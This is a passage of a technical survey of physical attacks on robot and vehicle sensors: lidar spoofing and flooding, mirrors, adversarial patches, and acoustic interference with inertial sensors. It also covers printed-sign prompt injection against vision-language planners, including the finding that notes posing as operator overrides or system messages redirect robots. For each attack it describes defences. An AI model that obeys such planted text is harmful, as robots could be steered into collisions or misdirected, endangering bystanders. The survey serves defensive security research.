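The team also tested a small vehicle controlled by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, but at much lower speeds. Without an attack, it stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under the removal attack, it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. In an injection test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. This vehicle had an older Velodyne lidar with a predictable scan, and Autoware detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points. Together,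 the tests make a high-speed collision plausible for a vehicle that depends on a single lidar, though nobody has demonstrated one. Whether the removal attack would still work if the vehicle compared its lidar data with camera and radar data is a separate question.

Slow robots are easier targets in one respect, because a sidewalk robot moving at 4 mph stays within range of a roadside device about nine times as long as a car at 60 km/h.

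### Pulse fingerprints and how flooding defeats them

Some newer lidars send two pulses for each measurement and vary the interval between them at random. The receiver accepts an echo only if its two pulses are separated by the same interval as the pulses sent. Manufacturers introduced this technique, called pulse fingerprinting, to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other, but it also blocks many false signals.

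The check has to allow for small timing errors, and flooding exploits this. If *T*ₐ is the time between attack pulses and *T*ₜ is the error that the lidar tolerates, the chance that some pair of attack pulses passes is, in an idealised case,

*P* = *T*ₜ / *T*ₐ, up to a maximum of 1

An attacker who does not know the secret interval can still get false pairs accepted by sending frequent pulses. With a tolerance of 10 nanoseconds and an attack pulse every 40 nanoseconds, the sensor would accept a false pair in one measurement out of four. If the attack pulses are closer together than the tolerance, a false pair always passes.

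Heat limits the attacker, because a laser that fires faster gets hotter and its pulses weaken until they no longer outshine the real echo. In Sato and colleagues' tests, ordinary flooding never removed more than about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted Hesai lidars. They then developed an adaptive version that fires only while the lidar is scanning the object the attacker wants to hide, which leaves the laser up to 97% of the time to cool. Within a window 20 degrees wide, it removed all the points from one lidar and 96% from the other. When they widened the window to 60 degrees, it removed 38% from the second lidar.

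On the road, the adaptive attack was much less reliable at short range. The table gives the results at 60 km/h and how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary flooding, Livox Horizon: attack success | Detected without attack | Adaptive flooding, fingerprinted Hesai AT128: attack success | Detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
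| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |

The last column weakens the evidence against the fingerprinted lidar. At 20 to 30 metres, its software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so a 50% attack success rate is hard to distinguish from ordinary misses. The evidence is much stronger beyond 50 metres, where the software detected the pedestrian every time without an attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate at short range mainly to their device, which often failed to pick up the lidar's light and so did not fire. They expect a better receiver to fix this.

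Fingerprints also differ in quality. A third lidar, the Livox Mid-360, had such a lenient check that ordinary flooding defeated it. Even if a data sheet lists "fingerprinting", a buyer should therefore ask how much of a scan survives a flooding test. Manufacturers cannot simply use longer sequences of pulses, because more laser power could harm people's eyes, and dividing the same power among more pulses shortens the lidar's range.

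### Varying the strength of the pulses as well

A chip from Keio University in Japan adds a second secret. For each measurement, the design of Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, chooses both a random interval Δ*t* and a random ratio *r* between the strengths of the two pulses. It accepts an echo only if

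|measured interval − Δ*t*| ≤ *τ* and |measured ratio − *r*| ≤ *ε*

where *τ* and *ε* are the tolerances. A dark or distant surface weakens both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the journey. Equally strong attack pulses can still match the interval by chance, but they fail the check on the ratio. An attacker who varies the strength of the pulses has to match two random values at once.

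In a flooding test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the method preserved 73% of the measurements, compared with 0% without it. The researchers worked indoors, imitated the pairs of pulses by scanning the scene twice at different laser strengths, and applied the strength check afterwards on a computer. The chip has therefore not yet rejected an attack in real time. The researchers tested only ordinary flooding. An attacker who records and resends the lidar's own pulses would copy both the interval and the ratio, and Nonaka and colleagues say this needs a separate defence.

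Another type of lidar, FMCW, emits a continuous beam of changing frequency and compares the returning light with the outgoing beam. Stray laser light rarely matches, so these lidars are harder to spoof, but Nonaka and colleagues consider them too expensive for most vehicles at present.

### Shifting the robot's position on the map

Many robots also use lidar for localisation. Their software slides and turns each new scan until it fits a stored map or the previous scans, a step called scan matching. If the software matches false points, the robot's estimate of its own position moves.

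Random false points achieve little, because thousands of real ones still hold the estimate in place. Nagata and colleagues therefore looked for places where a few points do most of the work. In a street with long, smooth walls on both sides, the walls fix the robot's sideways position, but sliding forward changes almost nothing in the scan. Only a few features, such as a building at the end, fix how far along the street the robot is. The mathematics makes this precise. For each point *i*, a matrix *J*ᵢ describes how the point's matching error changes when the estimated position and heading change, and the sum over all points is

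*H* = Σ *J*ᵢᵀ*J*ᵢ

The smallest eigenvalue of *H* corresponds to the direction in which the estimate is least certain. Points that constrain this direction receive a high score. A place is vulnerable if most of these points lie within the roughly 80 degrees that one spoofing device can affect. Open areas tend to be vulnerable, while places surrounded by buildings are safer.

In simulation, a device placed where this method chose caused position errors more than 12 times as large as a device placed at random. The researchers then attacked a ground vehicle outdoors from up to 50 metres away. Removal attacks produced errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres in three localisation programs, more than the width of a traffic lane, and injection attacks produced errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The attacker had to know the route in advance, which is realistic for delivery robots because many repeat the same routes.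 The vehicle used lidar alone, with no inertial sensors or GNSS, so the result is a poor guide to robotaxis. Operators can calculate the same score for their own routes and rely less on lidar where it is high.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier attack to built-up places. The attacker injects a false flat wall or corner, whose points all pull the position estimate in the same direction, and then moves it steadily nearer or farther. Scan matching discards pairs of points that are too far apart, so the attacker moves the wall slowly enough between scans for its points to be kept. The gradual takeover of a satellite navigation receiver works in much the same way. In simulation, 87.2% of attacks with a moving wall caused an error of at least three metres, compared with 22.8% with a stationary wall. Two of the three programs tested used inertial data as well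 as lidar.

The attack had a success rate of nearly 100% in indoor tests with a real laser. That figure comes from running the programs 100 times on each recording with different random starting values, so it does not cover 100 separate attacks. The attack needs a predictable scan, and the researchers expect it to be less effective against lidars that randomise their timing. They propose a defence, ISD-SLAM, that switches to inertial sensors when these contradict the position estimated from lidar.

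### Radio interference and mirrors

Strong radio waves, like lasers, can create false points. The detector turns light into a small electrical signal, and radio waves can induce a similar signal in the circuits behind it. Zhang and colleagues report in *ATLAS* that an attack of this kind, PhantomLiDAR (2025), injected 16,000 points, almost four times as many as PLA-LiDAR. The attacker does not have to aim a narrow beam at a small optical window, and a filter that blocks unwanted light gives no protection. But lidar models react to different frequencies, so the attacker needs to study the target's model first. Radio waves also weaken with distance, and metal shielding around the electronics reduces their effect.

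A mirror can create false lidar readings without any electronics. It deflects the lidar's pulse, which may strike a wall and return by the same path. The lidar treats the whole path as a straight line, so it places the wall directly behind the mirror. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the wall is 7 metres from the mirror, a false object appears at 12 metres. If the pulse never returns, the lidar detects neither the mirror nor anything behind it. Under the definitions used for cameras, a mirror is an altered object, but here the measured distance itself is wrong.

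Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects with mirrors that cost about $60. A mirror of 60 by 40 centimetres, placed between a parked car and a traffic cone four metres away, made the cone vanish from the point cloud, though a car that drove on would have hit the mirror first. To create a false object, they set up square mirror tiles at the corner of an intersection. Autoware classified the reflection as a car with 65% confidence with four tiles and 74% with six. The test car, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for the nonexistent vehicle in every successful trial. At shallow mirror angles, the false car appeared only a few metres away, which caused an abrupt stop.

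The attacker has to know roughly where the vehicle will drive to place the mirror, because the reflection appears only over a limited range of distances. The researchers tested one lidar family in clear, dry weather. Still, timing randomisation and fingerprints don't protect against a mirror attack, because the returning pulses are the lidar's own. Glass buildings and wet roads cause similar false points, so the record of a mirror attack may look like that of an ordinary reflection.

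A thermal camera showed the mirror as a cool patch on warm asphalt and detected no heat where the false car appeared. The absence of heat is not a fully dependable sign of a false reading, because a real obstacle can be the same temperature as the road. Yahia and colleagues also suggest recognising mirrors from the strength and shape of the returning pulse, but they have not built such a detector.

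### Checks on the finished point cloud

Software can also check the lidar's points for contradictions. A real car blocks the laser, so the ground behind it should be empty of points. If the lidar still measures the road and a wall behind a supposed car, the car is probably false. This method uses occlusion (which objects hide others) and the empty "shadows" that objects leave. Software can also track objects over time to find those that appear from nowhere, flicker, or move in ways no vehicle could.

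These checks work best against the sparse false objects used in early attacks. The real scene shows through the gaps in a false object made of a few hundred points, but a false wall that replaces almost every point across 80 degrees hides what is behind it. A mirror can also produce a consistent shadow. A strict check over time would raise false alarms, because a real car coming round a corner also appears suddenly.

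Flooding should be easier to notice, because it fills part of the scan with random points. Sato and colleagues suggest measuring this randomness and slowing the vehicle when it is too high. But this measurement cannot show whether anyone is standing in the affected area. In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested two standard filters that delete isolated points. The filters removed some noise but could not restore any objects, because the finished point cloud no longer contained their real distances.

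### Better detectors are not always safer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more accurate object detectors also cope better with attacks. They ran nine detectors on ATLAS, a benchmark that adds simulated attacks to real driving data from Waymo. It contains more than 460,000 point clouds from 195 drives.

Detectors that scored higher on ordinary data resisted removal attacks better. An attack covering 10 degrees hid the target from CenterPoint, the weakest detector on ordinary data, in 90% of cases, and from PTT, the strongest, in 68%. An attack covering 20 degrees hid it from each of the nine detectors in at least 94% of cases, including one that also used cameras. Detectors that scored higher on ordinary data were more easily fooled by injected cars. In the hardest setting, CenterPoint reported the false car in 32% of cases, while MSF-8f, one of the three best detectors on ordinary data,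 reported it in 54%. For most detectors, at least a fifth of these false detections had a confidence above 0.7, so a simple confidence threshold would not remove them.

The researchers suspect that a common training method teaches detectors to accept the kind of points an injection attack creates. To give a detector more examples, developers copy cars from one scan and paste them into others, even where a real car could not produce those points. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not retrain the detectors without the pasted cars.

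Detectors that combine several scans depended mostly on the latest one. In one test, the removal rate fell from about 90% to 15% with the first clean scan, even though three of the four scans in memory were still false. A robot may therefore recover quickly when an attack ends, but its memory gives it little protection while the attack lasts.

The absolute figures need some caution because the attacks are simulated, with removal rates taken from Sato and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has yet confirmed the ranking with a real laser. The benchmark also counts a real car as hidden if the detector's box overlaps it by less than 70%, so the detector may have found some "hidden" cars but placed them inaccurately. The comparison between detectors is more informative than any single percentage. For a fleet operator, it means that a new perception model needs its own test against both kinds of attack,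 even if it is more accurate in normal traffic.

### Recovering the hidden object

The real echo still reaches the detector during a flooding attack. The lidar loses it only when it picks the strongest peak and discards the rest of the signal. Yoshida and colleagues, from Keio University, Sony's chip company and elsewhere, recovered the echo by using the full signal.

PULSAR-Net uses the fact that modern lidars fire several lasers at once and record the echoes on separate receivers. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so the same attack pulses appear on all these receivers at the same moments. Real echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits a different surface. A neural network marks the pulses that look like an attack, the software deletes them, and the lidar then takes the strongest remaining peak. In simulation, PULSAR-Net recovered 82% to 90% of the points, while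 a simpler method, subtracting the average signal of all the receivers, recovered less than half.

The researchers trained the network entirely on simulated attacks and then tested it on a real lidar under a real flooding attack. It recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. Without the network, the detectors found almost nothing. The network processed about 32 scans a second on a high-end graphics card, which is fast enough for driving, but a small delivery robot is unlikely to carry such hardware.

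More than a quarter of the vehicles stayed hidden in the driving tests, so a robot with this defence still needs a safe response to an alarm. The method also works only if a real echo survives in the signal, and a beam strong enough to saturate the detector would leave no echo to recover. Most commercial lidars do not give customers the full signal. An operator whose lidars output only finished points would have to get this defence from the manufacturer.

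## False camera images, altered objects and printed commands

An attacker can falsify a robot's camera image by shining light into the lens. They can also deceive the robot with an altered object, such as a sticker or poster, that the camera records accurately. If the robot's software understands language, they can write an instruction on a sign. Better camera hardware helps mainly against light shone into the lens.

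### Light in the lens

Each camera pixel measures the light that falls on it during an exposure, up to a maximum. A strong beam drives pixels to that maximum and hides that part of the scene. The attacker controls roughly where the glare falls but little else, so the attack is closer to jamming than to spoofing. A flashing light gives slightly more control over the many cameras that expose an image row by row, because each flash brightens only some rows and leaves stripes across the image.

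Robots that measure distance with a pair of cameras are open to a more precise deception. An object appears in slightly different places in the left and right images, and the software calculates its distance as

*Z* = *f* × *B* / *s*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* is the distance between the cameras and *s* is the shift between the two images. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 10 centimetres apart, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 7 metres away. If an attacker creates a bright spot in each image with a shift of 35 pixels, the software places an obstacle at 2 metres, and a drone may brake or swerve. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, give six metres as the working range of an earlier projector attack on paired cameras.

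Attackers can also use light to alter the scene instead of the image. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier attacks that used brief projections, shadows and infrared lasers reflected off signs. People cannot see infrared light, but a camera without a good infrared filter records it. These attacks leave nothing behind once the light is off. Projections are hard to use outdoors because they fade in daylight and need a flat surface nearby.

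An infrared filter blocks attacks that use infrared light, and software can treat a saturated patch of the image as a blind area instead of an empty road. An attacker can keep the light below saturation to avoid this, but it then hides less. Neither measure stops an attacker from using sound to disturb a stabilised camera's motion sensor, which can blur the image.

### How a pattern survives distance and angle

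An attacker with a copy of a recognition model can calculate how a small change to each printed dot would change the model's output. They repeat the calculation, adjusting the pattern slightly each time, until the model makes the desired mistake. A pattern optimised for a single photograph usually fails as soon as the camera moves, because its size, angle and colours in the image change.

The remedy is to optimise the average result over many simulated views:

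minimise over *A* the average of *L*(*M*(*T*(*A*))) over random *T*

*A* is the pattern, *T* is a random change of view, *M* is the model, and *L* measures how far the model's output is from the one the attacker wants. Each *T* might tilt the pattern, shrink it, darken it or add noise. Only features that work across most of these views lower the average *L*. Attackers often add a penalty for sharp contrasts between neighbouring dots, because printing and distance destroy fine detail.

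Xie and colleagues used this method to print patterns on umbrellas that mislead person-tracking software. They also simulated a drone steadily approaching, which raised the average success score on four tracking models from 33.9% to 53.6%. The score is strict because it averages over easy and hard definitions of success.

The optimisation exploits features that one particular model responds to, including quirks of its training, and a model with a different structure or training data may not respond to them. When Xie and colleagues tried each of their best patterns on the other tracking models, the average score fell to 4.0%. Patterns made without the simulated approach did better, at 13.1%. One of these looked like a standing person, which may be why it worked best on other models, since any software that tracks people has to respond to a human shape.

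### Tests on commercial cars

Attackers rarely have a copy of the model inside a commercial product, so they have to optimise a pattern on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one. In a study presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang and colleagues tested how often this works on traffic-sign recognition in cars sold in the United States.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The candidates were the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the researchers did not reveal which four or which car produced which result. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign, optimised each on two substitute models, and put the printed patterns on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations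 of car, sign, attack and substitute model. They ran each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed every time. The other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar models in the original papers. One of the three attacks had worked on a commercial car in its inventors' own test but failed on every car here. Another had transferred in only 18.9% of its original tests but produced one of the two successes. Published transfer rates are therefore a poor guide to whether an attack will work on a particular product.

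The researchers then showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software discards an object within about three seconds of its disappearance, but these cars seem to store a sign's type and position until they have passed it.

Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose the approach to a sign consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to recognise and store the sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch *j* with probability *p*ⱼ. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

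chance of hiding = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ

chance of inventing = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, the attacker hides a sign 3% of the time, because the attack must work in all five, and invents one 97% of the time, because it needs to work in only one. The usual score, an average over all camera frames, would be 50% for both.

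Wang and colleagues used a formula to rescore the three hiding attacks on the models they were designed for. The success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. The formula probably exaggerates the fall because it treats the stretches as independent, when a pattern that works at one distance is likely to work at the next. Memory also does not fully explain the results on the real cars. The only car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that missed the stop sign had memory.

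The study suggests that false signs deserve more attention than hidden ones. The cars stored a real sign after one second, so a projected false sign might not need to last much longer. But the study tested the cars only against attacks that hide signs, and these systems display signs to a human driver. A robotaxi with stop signs on its stored map can also check that map.

### Drones that follow a person

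In a study that appeared at the same conference in February 2026, Xie and colleagues measured how a patterned umbrella changed the flight of drones sold to the public. A drone that follows someone draws a box around the person in each camera image and flies so that the box stays the same size, moving closer if it shrinks. The umbrella's pattern makes the tracking software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone approaches the person holding it.

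In a simple camera model, the drone stops at the distance

*d* = *λ* × *r* × *d*₀

where *d*₀ is the starting distance, *λ* is the umbrella's size relative to the person, and *r* is the length of the false box as a fraction of the umbrella's. If the umbrella is as large as the person and the box covers half its length, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops at 6 metres.

The researchers flew each of three products ten times.

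| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Within 0.5 m, close enough to crash, in six flights |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Within 0.5 m, close enough to crash, in eight flights |

The researchers captured a DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, which can reach a target nine metres away. Only the umbrella pattern that resembled a standing person deceived the commercial drones.

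The study also reports success rates of 100%, but only against tracking models that the team had copies of. For safety, a person carried the drone forward until the box returned to its original size. Some runs started six metres away, already inside the nine-metre capture range.

A delivery drone flies to an address and does not normally follow a person, so these rates do not apply to it directly. But the weakness could affect any robot that judges distance only by apparent size. A separate distance sensor would show the person getting closer while the box suggested the opposite.

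### Defences against altered objects

An attacker who knows about a defence can optimise a pattern to defeat both the model and the defence. This is called an adaptive attack, and a detection rate measured without one is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against a determined attacker.

Consistency checks look for movements and shapes that a real object would not produce. PercepGuard, for example, examines how a tracked bounding box changes over several frames. In Xie and colleagues' tests, its alarm rate was 61% against the basic umbrella attack but only 2.8% after they optimised the pattern to produce a box with human proportions. For VOGUES, which also checks the person's pose, the rate fell from 89% to 52%. VOGUES also raised an alarm 66% of the time for an ordinary umbrella, so it could not distinguish one from the attack.

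Contextual checks are harder to fool if they use a source that the attacker cannot alter. A map can show that a stop sign does not belong on a motorway, and lidar can show that a "pedestrian" is flat, although some specially shaped objects deceive camera and lidar together. An attacker can respond by choosing a place where the false object is plausible, such as roadworks, where a temporary speed limit would be normal and the map may be out of date. If the vehicle remembers signs it has detected, a defence against hidden signs needs to work only once during the approach, while a defence against false signs has to work throughout.

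Adversarial training adds altered images, labelled correctly, to a model's training data. An attacker can then optimise a new pattern against the retrained model or use a type of pattern that the training did not include. Most research on adversarial training concerns models that classify images, and Xie and colleagues knew of no version for software that tracks a single object. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a broader review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, covered 237 works. Of these, 115 dealt mainly with defences, and only 33 of those 115 were specific to autonomous systems.

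Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against every pattern up to a stated size. One method classifies many small pieces of an image separately and counts their votes. If a patch can touch at most *k* pieces, it can take at most *k* votes from the correct answer and give them to a rival. The answer therefore cannot change if

*n*₁ − *n*₂ > 2*k*

where *n*₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up. If a patch can touch 15 pieces, a lead of 31 votes is safe. An attacker can respond with an object larger than the guarantee allows, such as an umbrella that covers most of a person or a poster that replaces a whole sign. The guarantee also covers only the answer to one image, and says nothing about how the robot then moves.

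Blurring or compressing each image takes less computation but works poorly, because a pattern optimised over many views still works when some detail is lost. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tested this on two models that turn images and commands directly into robot movements. Even with the strongest compression, the attack succeeded in 90% of trials on one model and 100% on the other. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) also found that compression and blur alone did not stop its attack.

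### Signs that work as commands

Some robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. The operator's command reaches the model as text, but the model can also read writing in the camera image. If it treats that writing as an instruction, an attacker can give the robot orders by putting a printed sign in the camera's view. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

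In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) parked a vehicle in front of a small robotic car, so the correct command was to stop. They then added a printed sign telling the car to proceed. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 88% of cases with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with it to one side, compared with 4% without a sign. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. In one case GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision but still cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. The percentages measure the models' commands in response to photographs, not collisions.

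The wording of a sign mattered most, but its appearance also had an effect. In a simulated emergency landing, signs with optimised wording in plain black and white directed a drone to a crowded roof in 25.5% of cases. Optimising the colours as well raised this to 72.8%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked in the driving test, so bystanders might not understand a sign that misdirects a robot.

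False text labels can also mislead a robot. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put text stickers on objects in a simulated home, and the robot picked up and delivered the wrong ones.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, compared different kinds of text. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's next move. Each photograph included either one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless one reading "Have a nice day!" Neither the harmless note nor simple labels such as "Default fruit basket" ever caused an error. Notes written to sound authoritative, for example as an operator override or a safety rule, misled GPT-4o in 57% to 80% of trials and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 63% to 80%.

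More detailed commands did not always help. Notes that changed the sorting rule had no effect when the operator only named a basket. When the operator stated the whole rule, these notes succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o, perhaps because the command then contained a rule for the note to replace.

The model's written explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks. The overall success rate is therefore close to the share of trials in which the explanation mentions the note, multiplied by the share of those trials in which the model follows it. For GPT-4o, that is 0.351 × 0.767, or about 27%.

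| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Model follows the note when mentioned | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack success without a defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Success after an instruction to ignore scene text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Success after a second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Success after covering all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

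These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The test used clear photographs of notes in a fixed position, and no arm moved. Some other experiments use no camera. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a study of robot teams, gave the models the text of its notices directly. It describes its success rates as an upper bound because real text recognition makes mistakes.

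### Filtering text before it reaches the model

A filter can inspect text from a robot's surroundings before the language model receives it. *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested such a filter on a simulated wheeled robot in June 2026. Text-recognition software read a label, and a language model then sent the robot to zone A or zone B.

Without the filter, the attacks worked on all five models tested, and larger models were not consistently safer. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, sent the robot to the wrong zone in every run. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters never followed a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions, but always followed wordings that imitated system messages. Spoken commands also worked. In a test with one model, the robot followed a command in 29 of 30 runs even though speech-recognition software had badly garbled it. Dorzhiev also fed the robot false lidar data,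 but that attack requires access to the robot's internal messages, so it is hacking rather than sensor spoofing.

The filter uses fixed rules to look for suspicious words and formatting, and blocks any message that names both zones. It passes other suspicious messages to a second language model, which checks whether they are malicious. The filter stopped all the known attacks and allowed all 20 harmless commands. Dorzhiev then tried 19 disguised wordings 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2%) got through and misdirected the robot.

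That average overstates how dependable the filter is. One wording used synonyms missing from the filter's word list and succeeded 30 times out of 30. Another put hyphens between the letters and succeeded 28 times. The other 17 wordings never worked. An attacker who finds one good wording can keep using it, with a success rate close to 100%. The fixed rules classed both successful wordings as harmless, so the second model never examined them. The rule against naming both zones also suits a two-zone test better than a real delivery, where a legitimate message might mention two places.

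### Separating scene text from operator commands

Covering all text in the image stopped every attack in Samarakoon and colleagues' test, but a delivery robot may need to read a house number or a "sidewalk closed" sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three signs that all say "turn right". One directs traffic around a roadblock, one points to a car park, and an attacker has placed the third to send a vehicle off a cliff. A robot therefore has to judge each sign from its surroundings.

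Chang and colleagues found that six existing defences made robots miss too many useful signs. Their design separates the part that interprets the scene from the part that decides what to do, and checks whether each sign is reliable before it can affect the plan. It preserved more than 95% of the useful signs and reduced the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

Each of these methods has a weakness that attackers could exploit. A model told to ignore text in the scene still receives that text and may follow it. Even when the operator spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o followed two of Samarakoon and colleagues' notes every time. If the same model is used for a second check, it receives the same note and can make the same mistake. Covering text might fail against an arrow, or against lettering that the text detector misses but the model can read. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test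 attacks designed to defeat their defences. To get past a system that judges whether a sign is plausible, an attacker can put a convincing copy of an official sign where a real one might stand, since the image does not show who put it there.

Operators can limit the damage by restricting what a robot may do in response to text its camera reads. A sign could make the robot slow down, stop or ask for help, but a new destination would have to come through the operator's authenticated channel. A false sign, such as "sidewalk closed", could still delay a delivery but could not send the robot to another address.

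## Interference with motion sensors, radar and ultrasound

Inertial sensors are inside the robot and do not measure its surroundings, but sound and radio waves can still reach them. Radar and ultrasonic sensors face outwards, and an attacker can send them false echoes.

### How sound becomes false motion

A small accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the robot accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the sensor calculates the acceleration *a* from how far the mass has moved:

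*a* = −*k* × *x* / *m*

where *x* is the displacement, *k* is the stiffness of the springs and *m* is the mass. A gyroscope keeps a similar mass vibrating and measures how far rotation pushes it sideways.

The mass, like a playground swing, has a natural frequency at which small, regular pushes build up into a large movement, an effect called resonance. Sound consists of regular pushes of air pressure, so a tone near the natural frequency shakes the mass even if the robot is standing still. Some sensors have a natural frequency of a few thousand hertz, which is audible, while others have one above 20,000 hertz, which is too high for people to hear.

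Robots never shake thousands of times a second, so software could easily ignore such a fast vibration if it still looked fast in the data. But the sensor takes only a limited number of samples each second. If the tone has frequency *f* and the sensor takes *f*ₛ samples a second, the vibration appears in the data at

*f*(false) = |*f* − *n* × *f*ₛ|

where *n* is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Engineers call this aliasing. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) give the example of a 5,000 Hz vibration that looks like 500 Hz when a sensor samples it 1,500 times a second. At 4,500 Hz, exactly three times the sampling rate, every sample catches the mass at the same point of its swing, and the data show a constant acceleration.

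A filter in front of the sampling stage should remove fast vibrations, but a very strong vibration can exceed the range of the amplifier before the filter. If the amplifier cuts off the signal's peaks more on one side than on the other, the signal's average is no longer zero. The filter lets this average through as a steady false acceleration.

### The gyroscope and accelerometer experiments

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues played tones at 15 kinds of gyroscope. Seven resonated, and their readings fluctuated up to 31 times as much as normal. The manufacturers' documents listed resonant frequencies for five of the other eight, so the test may have missed some weaknesses.

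The researchers then built two drones, fixed a small speaker 10 centimetres above each gyroscope and switched it on in flight. One drone crashed in all 20 trials. Its software used the gyroscope's readings without checking them, so the commands to the rotors swung between minimum and maximum. The other drone kept flying normally. Sound disturbed its gyroscope only around the vertical axis, and a magnetometer also measured the drone's heading.

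Trippel and colleagues tested two samples each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, with a speaker 10 centimetres away. Fifteen models gave fluctuating false readings, which the researchers could steady by adjusting the tone, and 13 gave constant false readings because of their amplifiers. The researchers could control readings through aliasing for one or two seconds on sensors with irregular sampling and for up to 30 seconds on some others, and through the amplifier with no time limit. In one demonstration, a sound file playing on a phone disturbed the phone's accelerometer and so drove a toy car that the phone controlled by tilt. The US Department of Homeland Security issued a public alert about the findings, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves*.

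A steady false acceleration reading is dangerous for localisation because the position error grows with the square of time. The smallest error that Trippel and colleagues counted was 0.1 g, about 1 metre per second squared. Uncorrected, this error would shift the estimated position by about 50 metres in ten seconds.

The results varied widely between models. One small chip gave false readings of up to 7.9 g. Of the five models that one manufacturer sells for cars, three did not react and the other two stayed at or below 0.15 g. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger. A robotaxi with automotive-grade sensors may therefore be less exposed than a small drone, though the study did not test either. Some newer products are still vulnerable. *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful sound attacks on the accelerometers in virtual- and augmented-reality headsets.

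### Why a drone is more exposed than a wheeled robot

A drone cannot stay level without its inertial sensors. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), a study of a common open-source autopilot, describes how false inertial readings corrupt the feedback to its control loops. PX4, another autopilot, makes 400 corrections a second, so half a second of false readings affects 200 of them. An object falling freely from 10 metres hits the ground in 1.4 seconds, which leaves a remote operator almost no time to help.

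A robot on four or more wheels does not need sensors to stay upright, and it has no rotors that would speed up in response to a false tilt reading. False inertial readings can still disturb its estimated position and heading, but its wheel encoders measure movement separately, and it can stop while it checks the readings.

### Turning a stabilised camera away from its target

Many drones carry their camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to keep the picture steady. If sound makes the gyroscope register a rotation that is not happening, the gimbal turns the camera to compensate.

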